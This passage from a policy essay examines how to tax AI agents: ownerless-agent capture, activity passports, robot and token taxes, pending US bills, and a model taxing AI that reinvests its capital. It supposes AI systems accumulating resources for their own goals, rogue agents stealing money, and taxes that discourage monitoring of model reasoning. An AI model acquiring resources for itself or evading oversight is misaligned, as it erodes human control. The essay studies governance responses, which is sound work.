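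The incentives after a capture are more troubling. The AI may contain logs or code that identify its creator, who could then claim the AI by accession. The captor is more likely to keep the AI if that evidence disappears, and is the first person able to delete it. The tax authority would then lose the records it needs to tax the creator on past income. Paying people to identify owners would be better. The US Internal Revenue Service already pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects with their help in large cases, and a finder who could earn such a share would want to preserve the logs.

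A creator could also release an untraceable agent and have a friend capture it, which would give the friend clean title and perhaps a bounty. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, and some people began breeding rats, according to the historian Michael Vann.

Fagan passes over the cloud companies because they don't control the AI on their servers and have no more incentive than anyone else to improve it. That is a good reason not to give the AI to a cloud company like Amazon, but Fagan understates what Amazon can do. A host can suspend an account without decrypting its contents and has a record of how the customer pays. Fagan himself would consider assigning control of a malicious AI to a host that could easily quarantine or delete it. But a host earns money as long as the agent pays its bills. The translation business spends $600,000 a year on computing,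 and few hosts would voluntarily give up such a customer.

A legal duty could change that without making the host an owner. Cowen and Pearson say the clearest place to start requiring identification is computing, which every AI needs to run. They concede that some providers won't comply and that some agents will run on privately owned hardware.

Fagan also rejects government ownership by default. He argues that the government would control nothing until somebody captured the AI, and that its claim would discourage competitors from trying to capture it. His argument holds for the code, but the state may be able to reach the money separately. In Britain, ownerless property generally passes to the Crown, and American states take custody of unclaimed bank accounts. With a similar claim to an ownerless agent's earnings, a state could collect them from a bank or cryptocurrency exchange without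 capturing the encrypted code. Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, which would keep the money in place while a court decided the case.

Private capture is the most dangerous part of the plan. US law makes it a crime to break into an AI on somebody's rented server, and Fagan notes that legislators could change this to permit the capture of untraceable AI. But from outside, a hacker often can't tell an ownerless AI from one whose owner values privacy, and a hacker who broke into a legitimate business could claim it was an honest mistake. The AI might also end up with a bad owner. An AI built to steal is worth most to a thief, who can afford to spend more than honest rivals on catching it.

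Governments once faced a similar problem with privateers, the private ships they licensed to seize enemy vessels. A prize court had to approve a capture before the captor could keep the ship. Requiring a court order before any break-in, and paying only for shutting the AI down, would make capture much safer but also slower, and speed is one of Fagan's main reasons for choosing first possession.

### Splitting the value of a task

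For AI with a known owner, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose a much more detailed system in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*. Every agent or robot above a set level of computing or mechanical power would have an activity passport recording its identifier, legal owner, place of operation, type of task, energy and computing use, output, safety classification and the origin of its model. The machine would have no rights or debts of its own, and the company that benefits from its work would pay the tax.

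A second record, the factor-origin ledger, would split the value of each task into fractions credited to human labor, AI software, robots, data and ordinary capital. The company would add the software and robot fractions, multiply the sum by the value of the task, and subtract allowed costs such as electricity and computing. It would pay a levy on the remainder.

Syed and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery firm that replaces 100 dispatchers and drivers with 30 couriers, 40 AI agents and 50 delivery robots. In one month the firm adds $1,000,000 of value, of which the ledger credits 25% to the agents and 30% to the robots. That makes $550,000, or $500,000 after allowed costs. The rate starts at 12%, rises by 5.6 points because the firm cut 70 jobs, and falls by 3 points for retraining workers and 2 for safer deliveries. The levy is

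0.126 × $500,000 = $63,000.

Of the $63,000 levy, $25,200 would lower payroll taxes on the remaining workers and $37,800 would go into a public wealth fund. If the ledger credited the couriers with 40% of the value and the agents with only 15%, the levy would fall by a fifth, to $50,400.

Probably no one can measure these shares. Suppose an agent drafts a legal translation, a certified translator corrects and signs it, and it sells for $100. Without the agent, the translator could produce $20 of work in the same time, so removing the agent loses $80. Removing the translator loses the full $100, because customers pay nothing for an unsigned draft. These losses add up to $180 on a $100 job, so they can't be the shares.

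Syed and colleagues suggest several methods, including the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. The agent adds nothing if it comes first and $80 if it comes second, so its share is $40. The translator adds $20 or $100, which gives $60. But if the translator's pay for the job is $30, labor's share in the company's accounts is 30%, half the Shapley figure. The two figures measure different things, contribution and pay, and arithmetic can't determine which one a tax should use.

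The formula also requires data that nobody observes, such as what the translator would have produced alone. Five factors can be combined in 32 ways, counting the combination with none, and the delivery firm operates only one of them. Experiments could supply data on a few of the others, but no firm will test its robots without software.

A legislature could still prescribe a formula, much as US states divide up a company's profit, often based on where it makes its sales. Syed and colleagues accept that the shares would be approximate where humans and AI work closely together, and they propose standard sampling and simplified rules. They also expect firms to describe AI that replaces workers as AI that assists them. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expect firms to relabel AI activities to escape tax. They consider taxes on profits or on the use of AI instead,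 because the "pay" of an AI worker is hard to measure.

Even within one multinational, it is unclear whether tax law should treat branches' sharing of an AI agent as a service or as a transfer of intellectual property, according to Mayer Brown's *Companies Sharing of AI Agents Risks More Tax Fights* (2026). The answer affects how much profit each branch reports.

For oversight, the passport matters much more than the ledger. An official who wants to know who is responsible for a bad translation needs the agent's identifier and its owner's name, not the agent's 40% share of the value. Srinivasan (2026) similarly argues that activity logs can't connect a harmful act to the responsible developer unless the agent has an identity. Officials don't need the ledger to collect the ordinary profit tax either, since the translation company owes $21,000 however the credit is divided.

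### When the principal could not have known

An agent may do things that its principal neither foresaw nor could have prevented. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that the user may not have fully chosen the path to a harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes "autonomous drift" from cases where a person uses the agent as a tool or plans with it. Cowen and Pearson give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that thousands of people have set up in much the same way. They ask whether luck alone should decide which user is liable if one of those agents causes harm.

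This objection mostly doesn't matter for an ordinary income tax, which depends on who receives the money. It is stronger if the money never reaches the principal. Suppose the subtitling service keeps its $40,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet and only the agent has the key. Under Fagan's rule the company owns the money, but it can't spend it and may not know that it exists. In *Commissioner v. Glenshaw Glass* (1955), the US Supreme Court described income as gains over which taxpayers have "complete dominion", which the company arguably lacks. Congress could tax the company anyway, as it taxes some American shareholders on profits that their foreign companies haven't paid out. But those shareholders can usually find out how much the profits are, and this company may not be able to.

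A principal who can't control an agent's conduct still decides whether to use the agent, for which jobs and with how much checking. A tax on harm can influence those decisions, though it seems less fair because it charges the principal for conduct that the principal couldn't control. Suppose agents like the translator have a 2% chance each year of unpredictably causing $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $40,000 a year. If the state charged the company that amount, the company would keep $60,000 of its $100,000 profit and could carry on. If the chance were 6%, the charge would be $120,000 and the founder would do better to close the business. The founder can make the right decision in both cases without knowing how the agent might fail.

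Such a charge also deals with luck better than liability does, since everybody who uses the same kind of agent pays the same amount, whether or not their agent goes wrong. But somebody has to estimate the 2%, and new agents have little history to go on. A uniform charge also does not reward care, because a founder who checks every contract pays as much as one who checks none. The state could offer careful founders a discount, but officials would then have to find out how closely each founder supervises the agent.

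## Robot taxes and token taxes

The AI taxes that politicians propose most often are based on the value of a firm's robots, the amount of text its models process or the electricity its data centers use. Even a flat charge on translation agents would be more closely tied to how dangerous such agents are. Supporters of these taxes mostly want to protect jobs and replace lost revenue. Any effect on the control of agents would be a side effect, though one of the plans would give the government real power over AI developers by other means.

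### From robots to tokens

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on the law of robotics. One clause raised the possibility of making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that states could use the figure to calculate taxes and social security contributions. The Parliament dropped the clause before passing the resolution in February 2017.

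Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a robot tax the same month. He told the news site Quartz that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work pays tax on that income, so a robot that does the same work should be taxed similarly. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called this "protectionism against progress". *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) also cites Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, who argued that a robot tax would reduce hiring and wage growth where robots help workers instead of replacing them.

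Later in 2017 South Korea announced what newspapers called the world's first robot tax, which was a cut to an existing tax break for automation equipment. Companies could subtract 3% to 7% of what they spent on the equipment from their tax bills, and the government lowered that rate by up to two percentage points. A company that bought $1 million of equipment lost at most $20,000 of relief, and nobody owed any tax for having a robot.

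Gates returned to the idea in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens. He wrote that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot right away as a business expense. Employers can also deduct wages right away, however, so the real difference is the payroll tax. Gates replied to the critics of 2017 that they overlook the value of work to people and to society, and that a richer economy can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed.

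### The plans before Congress

The most detailed token tax is in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced in the U.S. Congress on August 6. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI developers would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue. These rates would rise when unemployment is above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas like construction and child care.

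Casar says the two measures are there to stop developers from escaping the tax by redefining a token, in an interview that TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces. They also have a less obvious effect. If *T* is the value of the tokens and *R* the revenue, the token measure gives the higher tax only when

0.02 × *T* > 0.03 × *R*, or *T* > 1.5 × *R*.

A developer that sells all its tokens at market price would therefore pay tax on its revenue. The token measure would matter for a developer that gives away many tokens or uses many itself, if the law counts those tokens as processed. A developer with $10 billion of sales would pay on the token measure instead once its free and internal use was worth more than $5 billion.

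Suppose the translation company spends its whole $600,000 computing budget with a developer that owes the tax and passes it on in full. At a 3% rate, the company would pay $18,000 more, and its profit before tax would fall from $100,000 to $82,000. The $18,000 is about a fifth of the $91,800 in payroll taxes that a human agency would generate.

One clear merit of the unemployment trigger is that the tax would raise little if AI companies are wrong about mass job losses, as Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, points out in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). But unemployment also rises for other reasons. The pandemic pushed it above 14% in April 2020, and under this formula the tax on AI would have risen too. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, notes that the Treasury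 could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession presumably wouldn't count.

AI-run firms might avoid the tax on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company that deploys such a model would pay the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A translation agency that replaced its staff with the model would therefore owe the tax. An AI-run translation business that never employed translators could argue that it had not reduced workforce costs, even if it drove an agency with human translators out of business.

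The bill went to two House committees and has three cosponsors. PRIA lists no votes on it. It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the government to own part of large AI and robotics companies. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the government until the government held half. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue the government another 100 million. It would also have to split off its other businesses. The bill has been with the Senate Finance Committee since June 18, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

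A public commission of seven would vote the shares and choose directors. Its goals would include worker welfare and public safety, and its directors could put those goals ahead of profits without shareholders being able to sue them. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, and it would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one. The tax is only a way of getting the shares, but owning them would give much more control than a tax rate could. That control would reach the translation agent indirectly, since a developer's safety rules apply to every agent that runs on its models.

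Ownership also brings the conflict between revenue and restraint into board decisions. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A commission that voted to delay a profitable but risky model could reduce everyone's payment.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced a third plan on September 24. It would tax digital advertising, AI use, measured by the data it generates, and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The proceeds would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it.

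Other Democrats would tax the data centers. *Tax AI and Invest in People* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026) proposes a tax on the energy they use. Andrea Salinas has a bill for a similar tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That revenue implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. Ron Wyden would tax the receipts of data center operators and end some of their current tax breaks.

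Not all AI companies have opposed the idea. In a policy paper quoted by Fortune, OpenAI suggested that governments explore "taxes related to automated labor", along with higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. It proposed no rates, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, gives the longest list of options. Ten of the 34 taxes fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The other five are general reforms, such as a wealth tax. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which helps explain why so many of the 34 taxes fall on something other than profit. A token tax would have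 raised some money, though very little, from the fifteen loss-making businesses in Andon Labs' trial.

Some entries on the list do depend on conduct. A data center could reduce its emissions tax by polluting less, and an employer could avoid a layoff tax by keeping its staff. But hardly any entries, apart from one on AI personhood, concern what an agent does once it is running.

### The tax gap between workers and machines

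The best economic argument for these taxes is that the current tax system already encourages companies to use machines instead of workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimates the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, counting income and payroll taxes. It estimates that the rate on equipment and software fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

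Suppose a translator is willing to do a job for $70 after tax. If the tax on labor is 30%, the employer has to pay $100, because the translator keeps 70% of it. With a 5% tax, software that costs $90 to build and run would cost the employer about $95 ($90 / 0.95). The employer therefore buys the software, even though society uses $90 of resources to replace work that the translator would have done for $70. If both tax rates were 30%, the software would cost about $129 and the translator would get the job.

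The write-off Gates mentioned is one reason the tax rate on equipment is so low. When a company deducts the full cost of a $100 machine at once, its bill under a 21% profit tax falls by $21, so the state in effect pays 21% of the price. The state later takes 21% of what the machine earns. For a machine that just breaks even, the two amounts cancel out and the effective tax rate is zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best tax rates in their model were about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by around 4%. With those rates, no separate tax on automation would be necessary. If Congress couldn't change the general rates that much, an automation tax of about 10% would help, provided that it applied only to tasks where machines are barely better than people. They assumed that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labor does.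 If investors respond much more strongly than workers, the best tax on capital is lower and the case for shifting taxes from labor to capital is weaker.

A token tax doesn't single out those borderline tasks, and it has the least influence where AI is far cheaper than people. If $6,000 of tokens can replace a translator who earns $60,000, a 3% tax adds $180 to the cost of the AI, which is too little to make any employer keep the translator.

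### When a small tax on robots pays

Economists usually start from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and consume but not what companies use in production, because taxing inputs makes the economy produce less from the same resources. One condition is that the government has enough other taxes to redistribute as it wants.

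Real income taxes fall short of that. A bookkeeper whose job is disappearing and a consultant who works two days a week may both earn $40,000, and the income tax treats them alike. A robot tax can help the bookkeeper in particular by making the competing machine more expensive, which supports the bookkeeper's wage.

A simplified calculation shows why the best rate tends to be low. Let *t* be the tax rate and *g* the value of this redistribution for each dollar of tax. Let *e* be the percentage by which robot purchases fall when the tax makes robots 1% dearer. Per dollar spent on robots, the gain from the tax is *g* × *t*, but the waste is roughly ½ × *e* × *t*², which grows with the square of the rate. The difference is largest at

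*t* = *g* / *e*.

If *g* is 0.08 and *e* is 4, the best tax is 2%. Its net benefit is 0.08% of spending on robots, or $80 million if that spending is $100 billion, which isn't much for a new national tax.

Three more elaborate models also give low rates. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), divide workers into those who do routine jobs and those who don't. Older routine workers can't switch, so a robot tax is worth having while they are still working. Younger people choose their occupations knowing that robots are coming, so the best tax is zero once the older workers have retired.

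In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), Uwe Thuemmel notes that routine workers mostly earn mid-range wages, less than managers but more than people such as cleaners. A robot tax that raises routine workers' wages brings them closer to managers but further from cleaners, so in principle the best policy could be a subsidy. Using US figures, Thuemmel finds that a small tax is best. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning rely less on a detailed model and more on measurements of how industrial robots have changed wages at different income levels.

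| Study | Best tax on robots | Why it is above zero | Why it can fall later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | About 5% at first, then zero | Older routine workers can't change occupation | Those workers retire |
| Thuemmel | Below 2% | Robots widen the gap between routine and better-paid workers | Robots get cheaper and fewer people do routine work |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% | Robots hold down some wages more than others | The case for the tax can weaken even as inequality grows |

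Casar's starting rates of 2% and 3% happen to be in the same range. That is weak support for them, because the studies are about machines that replace routine work, while the bill taxes AI that can also do the work of lawyers and programmers. The models also measure a machine's effect on wages and leave out any damage it might do, so a legislature can't use their rates to decide how much to charge for a dangerous agent.

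### AI for households and AI for companies

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The Future of Tax Policy*, would keep the rule against taxing inputs but allow taxes on AI that people consume. If a household pays $20 a month for a chatbot, a 10% tax adds $2, as a sales tax would. The translation company's tokens, by contrast, are an input. A 10% tax would add $60,000 to its costs, and the company might then use a slower or worse method just because the tax made tokens more expensive. The rule against taxing inputs also covers robots and computing power used in production.

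A value-added tax automatically distinguishes consumer purchases from business purchases. Each business charges the tax on its sales and gets back the tax it paid on its purchases, so the final consumer bears the cost. If the translation company sells a translated novel to a publisher, the publisher recovers the tax, and only the people who buy the book bear it. The United States has no federal tax of this kind. A token tax without refunds would apply to both the chatbot subscription and the company's computing.

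The blogger djarid (2026) objects in *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* that this approach protects AI capital from all taxation in the near term, while automation is reducing revenue from taxes on employment. Korinek and Lockwood do allow for taxing what AI systems accumulate in the longer term, but a government that loses payroll tax revenue in the next few years can't wait for that and would have to get the money from consumers.

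How harmful it is to tax machines also depends on whether they still make workers more productive. Economists generally think they do, so workers lose when machines become more expensive. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that advanced robotics and AI will undermine this relationship. According to TaxProf Blog, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that it holds as long as robots haven't completely taken over. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares a tax on computing to making ladders expensive to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands, and argues that it would be better to make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts.

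The comparison with ladders works if workers get to use the new tool. A translator whose customers now go straight to the AI-run firm has no use for it. Albrecht's answer is to redistribute the gains afterward, which could still leave that translator better off, but only if a government actually does it.

### Moving data centers and counting tokens

Critics of these taxes often warn that the industry would leave. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who expects that blocking data centers at home would only send the business overseas. The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower and simpler taxes, objects similarly to ending write-offs for data centers and prefers to tax the resulting profits. Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and do little to protect workers.

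This is a good objection to taxes on electricity, chips and buildings. It would also matter for control, since inspectors can't easily visit a data center in another country. It is much weaker against a tax at the point of sale. For this reason, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favor a surcharge on each use of a model. If a customer in Ohio buys tokens from a data center in Norway, the tax is due in the United States. They also argue that governments could enforce the surcharge with their existing infrastructure for tracking AI computing.

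Lincicome would start by removing data centers' existing subsidies, because he expects companies to build the centers anyway. People who want AI taxed more could support this, whatever they think of a token tax.

Defining what to tax is harder. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks, "What counts as one robot?" Any tax per machine has this problem. If the translation agent runs as one copy on Sunday and forty on Monday, the company could claim to have one robot or forty, depending on which was cheaper.

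Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can define a single token either. A fixed tax per token would be easy to escape, since developers decide how their models split up text. A developer that made its tokens twice as long would process half as many and owe half as much. A tax on the *value* of tokens avoids this, because the developer would have to charge twice as much per token to earn the same revenue, and 2% of that revenue would be unchanged. Most of the objection therefore doesn't apply to Casar's bill for tokens that developers sell, but it still applies to tokens they use themselves, which have no price.

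In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel, economists who want AI to be taxed more, also doubt that one tax can both slow AI down and raise much money. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI. In the TaxProf Blog interview, Casar responded to a similar argument by saying that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from a token tax grows with the job losses it is supposed to pay for. That is a fair reason to fund jobs with a token tax, though a government could also fund them from general revenue.

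### What a token tax would control

Faivre and Cen caution against judging AI taxes only as corrections for harm, and a token tax may be worth having for its revenue. Its basic defect as a means of controlling agents is that a firm's tax doesn't depend on the harm its agents do. If a hundred translation firms each spent $600,000 a year on tokens, a token tax would need a rate of 3.3% to raise $2 million, and each firm would pay $20,000. If one firm caused $2 million of damage and the others did no harm, that firm would pay 1% of the damage, and it would owe the same amount if it had caused none.

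The token tax applies the same rate to an agent that translates menus as to one that can move money out of a bank account, even though the difference in danger is visible in advance. Serious harm may also take very little computing. At a 3% rate, an agent that used $50 of tokens to steal $2 million would add $1.50 to the tax.

The tax can even discourage companies from checking their AI's work. Suppose the translation company spends $100,000 of its computing budget on a second model that checks the first one's output. At 3%, it pays $3,000 in tax that it could avoid by skipping the checks. Developers also monitor agents by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and this reasoning uses tokens too. The effect is small at 3% but would be substantial at about 15%, the rate that would match payroll tax. An exemption for safety checks would help if officials could tell them from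 ordinary use.

Slowing down every agent might still be useful, because it would give regulators more time to prepare. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI is getting cheaper. If the price of a given quality of AI work halves every year, a 3% tax delays the date when buyers can get that work at any given price by log₂(1.03) of a year, or about two weeks. Delaying it by a full year would require a 100% tax. Prices have often fallen faster than that, which makes the delay shorter.

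A token tax has one advantage over a profit tax. The developer pays it, so the state can collect it without knowing who the customer is. An ownerless translation agent that spent $600,000 on taxed tokens would contribute $18,000, slightly less than the $21,000 in profit tax it escapes. It would keep its tax advantage over the translation company, which has to pay both taxes. If the agent ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, no developer would be selling it tokens, and the state would have no known company to bill.

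A legislature could use this advantage to encourage registration. American payers already withhold 24% from certain payments when the recipient gives no taxpayer number. Congress could tax tokens at the same rate and refund the tax to any buyer who gave a taxpayer number and named the agent's owner. The translation company would get its $144,000 back. An anonymous agent would lose that amount, which is more than its whole profit, unless it could buy its tokens under someone else's name.

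## Taxing AI systems that own and reinvest capital

A token tax can raise money from an AI firm that buys its computing from someone else, but it would raise little from an AI system that owned its data centers and spent all its earnings on building more. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) asks how a state could tax such systems if they came to produce most of the economy's output. It proposes a yearly charge on the AI's capital, which comes to 4% in the paper's simplest case.

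### When an AI firm shows no profit

Most taxes fall on wages, profits or consumer purchases, and an AI firm that reinvests everything may generate almost none of these. Suppose an AI owns the translation business, along with $500,000 of computers, and spends the year's $100,000 surplus on more computers. The firm pays no wages, and no human receives a dividend to spend. American companies can usually deduct the full price of equipment at once, so its taxable profit is zero too. The firm owes nothing, although it now holds $600,000 of computers.

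This gap is partly deliberate. Deductions for depreciation and interest together roughly exempt the normal return on capital, which is the return that makes an investment just worthwhile. Many economists favor the exemption because taxing the normal return discourages saving, and the state can tax savers later, when they spend the money. But the state never collects that later tax from an AI that never buys anything for a human. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax everything the AI accumulates, whatever profit it reports. A 4% charge on the $600,000 would be $24,000, a little more than the $21,000 in profit tax that the firm would owe if it couldn't deduct the new computers.

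They would reserve this tax for a second stage of automation. In the first stage, AI replaces workers but humans still consume most of what it makes, so taxes on consumption can suffice. The second stage is hypothetical, and no AI can legally own property now.

Korinek and Lockwood describe two main ways that AI earnings could come to be reinvested rather than consumed. A few people might own the AI industry and be so rich that they don't want to consume more, so they leave the earnings in the business. Or AI systems might accumulate resources to pursue their own goals. The first could happen without any change in the law, and the state would still have human owners to tax. Making AI a legal person, as Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose, would remove one obstacle to AI systems accumulating resources for themselves.

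### A tax as a harvest

In the model, one AI owns all the capital, *K*. Each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, counting the capital that hasn't worn out, so output is *AK*. If *A* is 1.25, $100 of capital becomes $125 by the end of the year. The AI spends part of the output on its own purposes, which don't benefit people and which the state can't tax. The state taxes the rest at rate *t*, people live on that revenue, and the AI reinvests what is left.

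The AI and people both have logarithmic preferences, meaning that each doubling of their spending is worth the same, however much they already spend. But they may differ in patience. A benefit next year is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same benefit now, and β times as much to people.

With these preferences, the AI always spends the share 1 − γ of its output on itself and keeps the share γ. The tax doesn't affect this choice. A 4% tax makes next year's capital 4% smaller whether the AI saves a lot or a little, and a 4% cut is equally bad for it at any level, so it gains nothing by saving less. This gives

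*K* next year = (1 − *t*) × γ*A* × *K* now, and

human consumption = *t* × γ*A* × *K* now.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI's capital to a growing tree. A bigger harvest gives people more this year but leaves less to grow. After *n* years the capital has grown by a factor of (1 − *t*) × γ*A*, multiplied by itself *n* times. The logarithm of human consumption in year *n* is therefore

ln *t* + *n* × ln(1 − *t*) + terms that don't contain *t*.

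To find the best tax, they weight each year by β^*n* and add up all the years. The weights add up to 1/(1 − β), and the weights multiplied by *n* add up to β/(1 − β)², so the best tax maximizes

ln *t* / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − *t*) / (1 − β)².

The slope of this expression is zero when (1 − β)(1 − *t*) = β*t*, which simplifies to

*t* = 1 − β.

If β is 0.96, the best tax is 4%. It depends only on human patience. The AI's productivity and its own patience drop out.

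A 4% tax takes much more than 4% of the year's gain because it applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the gain. If γ*A* is 1.2, $1 trillion of capital becomes $1.2 trillion after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax on that total raises $48 billion, or 24% of the $200 billion gain.

Productivity drops out only because logarithmic preferences make two effects cancel. Fast growth rewards people for waiting, but it also means they will be richer later, which is a reason to take more now. Korinek and Lockwood think the wish to take more now is stronger in practice. Their general formula is

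*t* = 1 − β^σ × (γ*A*)^(σ − 1),

where σ measures how readily people put off consumption for a reward. The logarithmic case is σ = 1. With σ at 0.5, and the same values for β and γ*A*, the best tax is 10.6%, which they round to 11%.

### How fast the AI would still grow

Korinek and Lockwood chose these rates to raise money for people. They leave aside taxes meant to steer behavior or reduce the risks of AI, so they don't work out how far the tax would contain the AI, but their equations can be used to calculate this. With γ*A* at 1.2 and a 4% tax, capital grows by a factor of 0.96 × 1.2 = 1.152, or 15.2% a year, and doubles about every five years. Stopping this growth requires a tax of 16.7%, at which (1 − *t*) × 1.2 = 1 and the state takes the AI's entire gain.

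The table applies the same equations to an AI that starts with $1 trillion.

| Tax rate | Yearly growth of AI capital | Human consumption in the first year | Human consumption after 20 years | AI capital after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (best if σ = 1) | 15.2% | $48 billion | $813 billion | $16.9 trillion |
| 10.6% (best if σ = 0.5) | 7.3% | $127 billion | $522 billion | $4.1 trillion |
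| 16.7% (stops growth) | 0% | $200 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| 20% | −4% | $240 billion | $106 billion | $0.4 trillion |

People who expect to live off the AI want it to be large. This is true for any σ at which the formula works, because capital then grows each year by a factor of (β × γ*A*)^σ, which is above 1 whenever β × γ*A* is. With β at 0.96, the tax that is best for human consumption lets the AI keep growing if it would grow by more than about 4.2% a year untaxed. A legislature that wanted to contain the AI would have to set a higher rate and accept lower human consumption later.

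A fixed rate would also be an unreliable limit. If better technology raised γ*A* from 1.2 to 1.5, the tax needed to stop growth would double to 33.3%. Officials would have to estimate the AI's return every year and adjust the rate. It would be simpler to set a maximum amount of capital and take everything above it.

The tax also does not influence what the AI does with its money. An AI that spends its share on telescopes pays the same as one that spends it on weapons. The tax reduces the amount available for either only by leaving the AI with less capital than it would otherwise have had.

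### If the AI has other preferences

The AI's spending share stays constant only because Korinek and Lockwood give the AI logarithmic preferences. If it were more willing to wait, with a σ of 2, a γ of 0.9 and an *A* of 1.2, then by the same kind of calculation it would spend 2.8% of its output on itself without a tax, 6.7% with a 4% tax and 19% with a 16.7% tax. Taxing what the AI saves makes saving less attractive, so the AI spends more now. If people are mainly worried about what the AI spends money on, the tax could make things worse for some years. An AI that preferred steadier spending would save more in response to the tax.

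Korinek and Lockwood say the state should tax the AI's own spending if it can. That would not discourage saving, but officials would have to distinguish spending from investment. A new data center could be either, depending on what the AI does with it.

It is also unclear whether a real AI would have stable preferences of this kind. Anthropic's AI shopkeepers put pleasing customers ahead of making money. If an AI reinvested everything only by default or because of its instructions, a tax would predictably slow its growth without changing its behavior.

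### Other owners and other countries

In reality there would be many AI systems in many countries, so capital could move to escape a tax, which it could not do if a single AI owned everything. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of AI capital, growing at 20% a year before tax, and only one taxes it. After 20 years, the country without the tax has 2.3 times as much AI capital if the other charges 4% a year, and 38 times as much if the other charges the 16.7% that stops growth. A country could perhaps sustain the 4% tax alone, but it would need an international agreement to stop AI capital from growing without falling far behind. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest, among other measures, progressive taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership of assets. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, partly because countries that adopt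 them might lose ground to countries whose people have less power.

The owner may also be abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign multinational. Local businesses deduct the license fees they pay the multinational, which books the income elsewhere, so corporate tax raises almost nothing. A levy on digital services raises the most revenue, while withholding tax from the fees and rebating the proceeds does the most to reduce inequality. The multinational gradually buys up the country's capital by reinvesting its income, and the withholding tax also slows this the most. In this model, a tax helps people keep control of their economy by limiting how much of it the multinational comes to own.

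Humans could still own the capital, but with ownership concentrated in very few hands. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors owning nearly everything. They consider a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). These owners might be much easier to tax than an AI because they can be identified and have a place of residence, but they could also lobby against the tax.

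### Whether the AI would keep paying

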